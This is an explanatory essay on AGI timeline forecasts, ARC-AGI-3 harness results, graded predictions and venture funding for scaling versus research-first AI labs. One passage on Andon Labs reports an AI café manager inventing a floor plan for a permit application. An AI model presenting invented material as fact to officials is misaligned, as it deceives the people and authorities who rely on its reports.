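The last two scores belong to the same model, and the difference between them comes mainly from memory. ARC Prize tests every company's models with the same standard harness, which lets the model keep only its own notes and a record of recent play between moves. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to reconstruct its plan from what remained. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

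The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that these runs used 49 percent fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved.

ARC Prize originally planned to report no scores that depended on a harness, because researchers can write so much advice into one that the score reflects their intelligence rather than the model's. The Decoder reports that Chollet considers it fair to use memory settings that are available to any customer, if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

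One odd result also suggests that memory was the problem. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent with reasoning set to "none" but only 17.5 percent with it set to "low". This may be because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Supporters of the existing-systems position can therefore cite the 37-point gap as evidence. Nobody retrained Astra between the two runs, and better memory software raised its score almost to the maximum. With the adapter and no private reasoning, it scored 96.7 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning on the standard harness.

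But software alone wouldn't have been enough. Similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games, which are easier, still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Good memory helped Astra more because Astra was a better model. Astra's 62.7 percent on the standard harness is the fairer score to compare with March's 0.50 percent, and supporters of near-term scaling can point out that the rise took less than six months.

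The efficiency finding is the hardest to reconcile with the long-research position. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing far more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Anyone who claimed that present methods can't produce quick learning in an unfamiliar setting must abandon or at least narrow that claim.

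The score counts only experience inside the game, not what the model learned beforehand. Chollet's definition takes prior knowledge into account, but outsiders don't know how many similar games OpenAI used in training. The games are also short, and their rules never change. ARC Prize says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. By contrast, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might look back on this model as the arrival of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

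Astra is also expensive. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers earned about $18 for each game they finished. Entries in ARC Prize's open competition, by contrast, have to run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, published in November, argues that perceiving the grid correctly matters more in these games than planning.

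### Forecasts that have come due

ARC Prize was one of many forecasters that underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

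| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters in 2022: 2.3 percent chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Happened in 2026 |
| Task length at 80 percent success, on METR's tests | Most of the forecasters Todd compares: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
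| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at the largest AI company | *AI 2027* scenario: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of code that AI writes | Amodei in March 2025: 90 percent within three to six months | 80 percent at Anthropic in mid-2026 |
| Overall progress | *AI 2027* scenario | 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace |

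The Olympiad forecast comes from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Williams (2026) cites it in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* as evidence that people with extreme views on AI have often made better predictions than their critics. In 2026 the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its current panel was substantially underestimating progress.

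Todd, who sits on that panel, also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. By September 2026 AI had solved 94 percent. He had also given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within the range he had given and two were much too slow.

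He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured progress in percentage points, but on a steadily rising curve of this kind, doubling from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as doubling from 10 to 20. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the best score rose by 7 points between March and July. A forecaster might have expected another 7, but the next two records were 30 and 63 percent.

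These misses are less independent than they look in a table. If the faster trend was the main surprise, failing to predict it would have led forecasters to underestimate progress in mathematics, programming and task length all at once. The misses are therefore weaker evidence about forecasters' judgement on other questions than the same number of unrelated errors would be.

Optimists made mistakes too. After the first reasoning models, many people in the industry shared Amodei's hope that training on mathematics and code would carry over to other work. According to 80,000 Hours, that hope faded during 2025, when models that had become much better at mathematics still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. Agents improved greatly at the end of the year, but 80,000 Hours attributes this to direct training on such tasks. Amodei could answer that the range of training tasks is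 still too narrow.

Several critics were surprised at the same time, having said that agents would need continual learning, world models or some other large advance before they could be useful. Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that programmers began to leave whole projects to agents in December 2025, even though there had been no visible progress on those problems. As far as he can tell, more compute, data and reinforcement learning had made each step reliable enough for long chains of steps to succeed. He admits that he had just finished explaining why forecasters were becoming more cautious.

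*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the hardest forecast to grade because its scenario wasn't quite its authors' central forecast. In the scenario, companies automate AI research in 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo says the scenario described the most likely continuation at each point, but the authors' median dates were later than those in the story.

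The Project estimates, in a figure Todd cites, that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between about July 2027 and February 2028. That makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts, although the Project graded its own work. So far the scenario has mostly depended on progress continuing rapidly. The hardest part to get right starts in 2027, when it depends on a sharp acceleration, and being nearly right about the earlier period is much weaker evidence for that.

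Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate than those about benchmarks. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd expected the same and thinks they were right.

### Where the medians stand

| Forecast | What has to exist | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April–May 2026 | AI that outdoes the top tenth of professionals in nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
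| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2098 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a conversation test and some exams, and learns an old video game | None | August 2028 |
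| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: one system that passes a long conversation test, harder exams and a programming test, and can assemble a model car | None | October 2032 |

The condition on the Institute's forecast matters because the panel's median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80 percent. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40 percent, and it doesn't reach 50 percent until later. This calculation is rough, because combining the medians of two separate questions doesn't give any particular panellist's view.

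AI Impacts's dates have moved earlier since the previous round, from 2047 to 2042 for tasks and from 2116 to 2098 for occupations. But respondents answered the latest round in December 2024, before most of the progress with agents, and their answers again don't fit together well. They gave 2054 for a major open problem in mathematics, twelve years after their date for machines doing every task better than people. Perhaps they didn't count a problem that no human has solved as one of the tasks. Even so, their median for the mathematics problem was wrong by 28 years, which gives little reason to trust 2042 or 2098 to within a decade.

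At the start of 2025, the median forecast for "general" AI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, was July 2031. By early 2026 it was November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours, and it has since moved earlier, to October 2032. Over about 18 months in which AI beat nearly every benchmark forecast, the expected date moved 15 months later, and the expected wait went from six and a half years to six and a quarter.

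This may be reasonable, because the definition requires a robot that can build a model car, and results in mathematics and programming provide little evidence about that. It could also be stubbornness, since the same forecasters might be repeating Todd's mistake.

The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later before moving them earlier. During 2025 it added one to two years to account for AI research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. Demis Hassabis's forecast has hardly changed. In early 2025 he said that AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030, a range that includes the dates he gave in October 2026.

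### What a year of results can't settle

Most of the forecasts that AI has beaten concern work with quick and exact feedback. Results on messier work are much weaker. On OpenAI's GDPval, a set of well-defined professional tasks, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 percent of the time, although the graders were AI systems. But on AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of work with thousands of disorganised files and people who want different things, the same model met every requirement on only about 3 percent of tasks, as Wiblin reports.

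The company Andon Labs has put AI models in charge of real businesses. At its café in Stockholm, the AI manager found an electricity supplier and directs two baristas. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, which the café has no way to cook. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. A shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco lost $30,000 in about three months. Many cafés and shops run by people also fail, and two businesses are too few to prove much. Still, this is some progress, which Wiblin describes as going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure." Earlier AI managers lost track of what they were doing.

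Wiblin thinks nobody can yet say whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or messy ones, because tests of the two have no common scale. Short timelines look plausible if the performance gap is closing, but if it is widening, AI could keep beating benchmark forecasts for years while most jobs still need people.

There is a more general reason why success on tests doesn't settle the question. A result favours one position over another only if the two positions expected it to different degrees. Bayes' rule states this exactly:

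new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if A is right / chance of the result if B is right)

Suppose supporters of near-term scaling would have given a near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score within six months a 30 percent chance, and supporters of the long-research position 10 percent. The result should then triple the odds in favour of near-term scaling, so someone who started at even odds would end at 75 percent. A gold medal in a mathematics contest should hardly move the odds, because both sides would have given it nearly the same chance. Sutskever thinks models resemble a student who practised for 10,000 hours, so he would expect them to win such contests too.

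Extending a short trend over decades is also risky, because the growth in spending behind it can't last. According to 80,000 Hours, at current rates AI companies will have few chips, engineers or power supplies left to take from other uses by about 2032. A forecaster who follows the trend could therefore be right about every year up to 2030 and still be wrong about the 2030s. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will go, but not the direction.

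Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil expect AI to develop in the same direction but at different speeds. In their November 2026 discussion, Patel asked them how likely an intelligence explosion (a rapid feedback loop that produces AI more competent than any human expert) was before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent and Erdil put it at around 20 percent. Both consider that difference fairly small and agree that even a chance of around 20 percent requires a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040, but he sees a substantial chance that the wait will be very short.

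Their expectations for 2027 are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Anyone will be able to check Erdil's predictions at the end of the year. If they come true, he will have judged the near future well, but that won't count against Kokotajlo, whose faster path would probably include the same advances.

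An intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028 would settle most of the argument, but the lack of one would be much weaker evidence. If Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at 55 percent and Erdil puts it at 20, they put the chance of no explosion at 45 and 80 percent. If none happened, someone who had thought the two views equally likely to be right should then give Erdil's a 64 percent chance and Kokotajlo's 36. This would not be evidence for full automation in 2040 in particular, because someone who expects it in 2060 would also have predicted no explosion before 2029.

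## How the positions direct research and money

Investors have to act on forecasts of human-level AI before anyone can check them. Sequoia Capital, a large Silicon Valley venture-capital firm, has published arguments for two of the three positions. In January 2026 its partners Pat Grady and Sonya Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. A month earlier their colleague David Cahn had written that AGI would come in the 2030s at the earliest. Around the same time he announced an investment in Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory trying to make AI learn from far less data.

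### Bets on one year and bets on ten

David Cahn, in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, sorts AI spending by how long the investor will wait. People who believe in scaling want the biggest possible cluster of chips and favour projects that pay off in one or two years. People who believe in research think AGI is two or three breakthroughs away, so they should also fund projects that take five to ten years. Cahn expects most of these longer projects to fail, but together they would test many more ideas. He accepts that the two approaches overlap, because better methods make chips more productive and researchers need chips to test their ideas.

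His case for many unlikely projects depends on the chance that at least one succeeds. If *n* independent projects each have a chance *p* of finding the missing method, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a hundred projects with a 2 percent chance each, it is 87 percent. At $180 million apiece, the size of Flapping Airplanes' first round, they would cost $18 billion. But nobody knows *p*, and the projects wouldn't be fully independent. If data efficiency turns out to need hardware that doesn't exist yet, for example, most of them would fail together.

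Cahn also separates investing for profit from investing to reach AGI. He thinks the profit will go to companies that build products on existing models, because customers use so little of what the models can already do. He thinks reaching AGI needs research. So he disagrees with Grady and Huang about whether AGI is here, but all three would fund a company that sells AI agents to law firms.

Cahn is more doubtful about data centres. In his December 2025 essay *AI in 2026*, he predicted a "Year of Delays" for both data centres and AGI. A data centre takes about two years to build, so many projects announced in 2024 were due to open in 2026, and he expected shortages to delay them. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, had increased its revenue by 50 percent since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10 percent, and its customers couldn't force it to expand faster. Generators,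 cooling units and skilled builders might also run short, and one missing part can delay a whole site. Cahn said companies storing new chips in warehouses would be a clear sign of trouble. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had already said in November 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in.

The forecast of delays was only partly right. Individual sites may have opened late, but the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the worst shortage was in memory, which Cahn hadn't singled out. He also wrote that the "new consensus" was AGI in the 2030s at the earliest, relying largely on Patel's interviews with Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever. That consensus didn't last long. By autumn 2026 Hassabis was estimating that AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2029, and the AI Futures Project had moved its dates earlier several times.

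Cahn's prediction about customers did better. He expected people to adopt AI quickly whatever happened to the AGI timeline, and they did.

### Flapping Airplanes

Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded Flapping Airplanes in late 2025. They believe that a shortage of data is holding AI back and that better learning methods can overcome it. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Olmo 3's training data amounts to about 45,000 childhoods of language, which is below that range, but Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens, falls within it at about 270,000.

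The founders are considering changes to the basic method of training. They may use new loss functions (ways of scoring a model's errors) and might replace gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting parameters. If either change worked, a company with only a few thousand repair reports could train a model on its own machines' faults. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026) lists this kind of customisation as one of the main commercial hopes.

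Smith warns that a data-efficient model might not be cheaper to run, because he suspects it could be larger than today's models, as the brain is. Experiments by Kim and colleagues partly support him, since their best results on scarce text came from models with several parameters per token. Solving the data problem this way would increase demand for chips.

In January 2026 the company was two months old and had 11 people. It had decided to put off seeking customers and revenue because selling to companies would take time away from research. It had just raised $180 million, at a valuation that Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) puts at $1.5 billion.

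By October it had raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). It still had no product on sale, and the founders had broadened their pitch. Cahn had written in January that the bottleneck was data rather than compute, but Asher Spector now said demand for AI would outgrow the supply of both chips and data. The company was writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and Spector thought even 10 percent more performance per chip would be extremely valuable.

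He is probably right. Buyers were spending about $240 billion a year on AI chips at the end of 2025, so 10 percent more performance would have been worth roughly $24 billion a year to them. Chip software also gives the company something to sell if its ideas about learning fail. But neither progress on chip software nor a higher valuation would show whether a model can learn from a childhood's worth of text.

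The investors' accounts give little technical evidence for the company's thesis. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* is mostly about the founders' characters, and one of the firm's partners was texting another about his excitement when Ben and Asher Spector had only begun to think of starting something. Cahn similarly says the brothers struck him as founders so good that an investor would back them whatever they were working on. He also found the idea convincing. But because these investors would have backed almost any company the brothers started, their investment is weak evidence that this one is right about data.

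### Other laboratories that put research first

| Laboratory | Founder | What it is trying to build | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | Ben and Asher Spector, Aidan Smith | Models that need far less data | $1.18 billion in two rounds |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever and others | Systems that generalise as reliably as people | About $3 billion by April 2025, then several billion from Nvidia in 2026 |
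| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models | About $1 billion in March 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Agents that learn from their own experience | About $1 billion sought in early 2026 |

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016. He shares Sutton's belief in learning from experience, and the two wrote an essay about it in 2025. Sequoia's podcast, *Training Data*, introduced his laboratory's project as "A Superlearner for the Age of Experience". The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Sequoia was leading the investment in it.

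The founders expect different waits, 5 to 20 years for Sutskever and perhaps ten for LeCun, and they are betting on different approaches. If LeCun is right that models need to predict the physical world, a laboratory that gets more out of text may be improving the wrong kind of system.

Several smaller or newer companies have similar aims. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to build models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data. That would reduce Olmo 3's 45,000 childhoods of data to 450, a huge advance, but the model would still need far more data than a child. The Decoder reports that Tworek was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. The company's long-term plans include self-replicating factories and making other planets habitable.

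Thomas Reardon, a co-creator of Internet Explorer, wants to use ideas from the brain to reduce the energy AI needs. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that he was raising money for his company, Flourish, and that Lux Capital and Google Ventures had agreed to be major investors. Reardon is a venture partner at Lux. Stanciuc says Reardon was seeking about $500 million, and that another new research lab, Mirendil, raised $200 million in June.

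Most of these people gain financially if others accept their view of AI. Sequoia lists Cahn alongside the founders on its page about Flapping Airplanes. If the reported valuations include the new money, the $180 million from the first round bought 12 percent of the company. The second round would have diluted that to 10 percent, worth $600 million. On paper, the early investors would have more than tripled their money, though the company has nothing on sale yet. Jensen Huang sells the chips that scaling needs, and Dario Amodei raises money for a company whose value depends on fast progress. Tworek says he left OpenAI because fundamental research was no longer a priority there, and he is now asking investors to fund it.

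A financial interest doesn't make someone wrong. LeCun criticised language models for years before he had a company to promote. The largest investors tend to back several positions at once, so their essays are a less useful guide to what they believe. GV's *Better Wings* attacks the "scale orthodoxy" of the big laboratories, but cites as a good sign that firms which backed those laboratories are also backing Flapping Airplanes. GV is the venture arm of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is spending more on data centres than almost anyone. Sequoia has stakes in OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and companies that sell AI agents. Nvidia has invested in both Safe Superintelligence and Flapping Airplanes, and it sells chips to their competitors.

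### The size of the two bets

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That was 77 percent more than in 2025. In July, Amazon raised its plan from about $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet raised the top of its range from $190 billion to $205 billion. These two changes bring the total to about $760 billion.

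The four laboratories in the table had raised or were seeking roughly $6 billion before Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence, and perhaps $10 billion with it. The four big companies plan to spend about 75 to 125 times as much in 2026. They spend about as much as Flapping Airplanes has raised in total every 14 hours.

The ratio exaggerates how much more money goes to scaling than to new ideas. Capital spending includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and many of the AI chips run existing models for users instead of training new ones. The big companies also do their own research. The small laboratories, meanwhile, will spend much of their money on chips, so some of the research funding will pay for the same data centres.

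OpenAI's plans show how quickly such figures change. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. The two totals cover different periods and may count different things, but even the lower one is around 60 times what the four research laboratories have raised or sought.

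### What each bet loses if it is wrong

| What investors fund | Present methods reach human level by about 2030 | Human-level AI takes about 20 years | Existing systems are good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and larger training runs | The largest payoff, though competition may hold down profits | The chips wear out first, so present products have to pay for them | Chips that serve users pay off, and ever larger training runs don't |
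| Research-first laboratories | Larger companies overtake them or buy them | They may own the missing method, but their investors wait a long time | Cheaper training is still worth selling |
| Products that use today's models | A new model may do the product's job by itself | Companies have time to win customers, but only for work that models can do | The quickest and safest payoff |

Owners of data centres have the most money at risk. AI chips last about five years before they fail or cost too much to run compared with newer ones, so chips bought in 2026 will need replacing by about 2031. If the only reward were human-level AI in 2046, a company would have to buy and scrap four sets of chips before then, and buy a fifth to run the new system. Buildings and power connections last longer, but chips are the largest part of the cost.

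Revenue from existing systems could pay for the chips without AGI. Since 2023 Cahn has used a rough calculation of how much revenue that would take. He starts with Nvidia's yearly chip sales, doubles them to cover buildings, power and everything else in a data centre, and then doubles the result to leave the companies that use the chips a 50 percent gross margin:

revenue needed = 4 × yearly chip sales

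In 2024 this gave him $600 billion. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, an annual rate of $356 billion, so the same calculation now gives about $1.4 trillion. If that revenue is spread over five years, the chips from one year of sales would have to bring in $285 billion a year. If sales continue at this rate, five years' worth of chips will eventually be in use at once, and together they will need to bring in $1.4 trillion a year.

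AI companies are still far below that, although they are growing quickly. Cahn wrote in December 2025 that AI brought in tens of billions of dollars a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and a report in August had given only "over $40 billion". The two reports may define revenue differently, or one may be wrong. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

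If both of the higher figures are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what Cahn's calculation requires. The gap would close in a little over two years if revenue tripled every year, or in almost three and a half if it doubled. Either would be soon enough for the chips of 2026 to earn something back, but companies keep buying more chips, which raises the revenue required. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the money Google and Meta make when AI improves their search results and advertising.

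The people paying for near-term scaling can profit even if they are wrong about AGI, but only if customers find existing systems useful enough to keep spending more. The evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, but only a minority of respondents in McKinsey's survey reported any contribution to profit from AI. If customers cut back before the chips have paid for themselves, the owners will lose money even if human-level AI arrives in 2035. Cahn similarly warns that today's data centres could be outdated if AGI comes later than their owners expected.

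A long wait also hurts the people who fund research. Suppose an investor wants a return of 20 percent a year and thinks Flapping Airplanes has a 10 percent chance of success, with nothing left if it fails. The company would then have to be worth this much, in billions of dollars, when it succeeded after *t* years:

value = 6 × 1.2^*t* / 0.1

| Wait for success | Value needed |
|---|---|
| 5 years | $150 billion |
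| 10 years | $370 billion |
| 20 years | $2.3 trillion |

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so the first two figures are possible for a company that owns a much better way to learn. The third would require it to become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Later funding rounds that diluted the investor's stake would raise all three figures. Most venture funds have to return their investors' money after about ten years, so Sequoia's five-to-ten-year research bet makes financial sense only if the missing idea arrives early in the long-research position's range. If the idea is twenty years away, the natural funders are governments, universities and charities.

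The greatest risk to a research-first laboratory is that current methods succeed sooner than its founders expect. A large company with automated researchers might find the learning method the laboratory is looking for first, or succeed without it. But the loss would be small compared with the sums invested in data centres, and some of the staff and software would still be valuable to a buyer.

A company that builds products on existing models can lose its advantage when those models improve. It might spend two years making an agent that can check contracts, only for the next general model to do it without special software. If models improve slowly, the company has more time to win customers and learn their habits. It can therefore benefit from the delay in AGI that Cahn predicted, as long as existing models are good enough for the job its product does.

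### Where researchers go

Cahn worries that investment in scaling could delay AGI. Companies offer talented young people far more than a university can, so fewer of them start doctorates, and those who join a company mostly work on scaling up existing methods. He argues that corporate politics favours ideas that are already popular, while scientific breakthroughs often begin as unpopular ideas that take years to validate. Flapping Airplanes is supposed to solve this by giving researchers the independence of a doctoral student, but with better pay.

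It also competes for the same people. Cahn writes that the founders want people who would once have done doctorates or joined trading firms, and GV mentions high-school prodigies and mathematics olympians. Every student who goes there instead of to a university is lost to the doctoral programmes that Cahn says are short of talent. That may still be worthwhile if the laboratory really gives them more freedom. But a university researcher normally publishes what she finds, including what failed, whereas a company has reasons to keep its best ideas secret, as Sutskever already does. Ten laboratories that don't share their failures could each spend a year on the same unworkable idea.

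Work on data efficiency is also unusually cheap, which strengthens Cahn's case for protecting universities. Experiments like those of Kim and colleagues and the BabyLM entrants use so little text that a doctoral student can do them without a data centre. Testing whether the results hold for a model the size of Olmo 3 is much more expensive, so universities need help from companies or governments to do it.

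AI systems like the one behind Yang and colleagues' BabyLM entry might make the shortage of students matter less, but that system worked on a problem with a clear score, whereas the unpopular ideas Cahn has in mind often have no good score for years.

It is hard to tell how much effort the large companies give to new ideas. Tworek's complaint about OpenAI suggests that they have little patience for work that might replace the present method. Demis Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that his company divided its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, and that he expected AGI to need both. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models. But an experiment can test a new theory of learning or find the best settings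 for the next large model, and these figures don't separate the two.

Expectations about timing also affect safety plans. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence to work directly on superintelligence, without first selling ordinary products. He told Patel in 2025 that he had since come to see gradual release as more important, because people find it hard to prepare for a powerful system they can't see. Even Erdil, who expects a fairly long wait, agrees with Kokotajlo that the chance of a short one calls for serious planning.

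People who expect a long wait also have reason to fund research early, because training researchers takes time. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will finish in about 2031. Kokotajlo forecasts that AI will have taken over most of the research by then. Under Sutskever's forecast, the student would graduate near the start of the period when someone might find the missing method.
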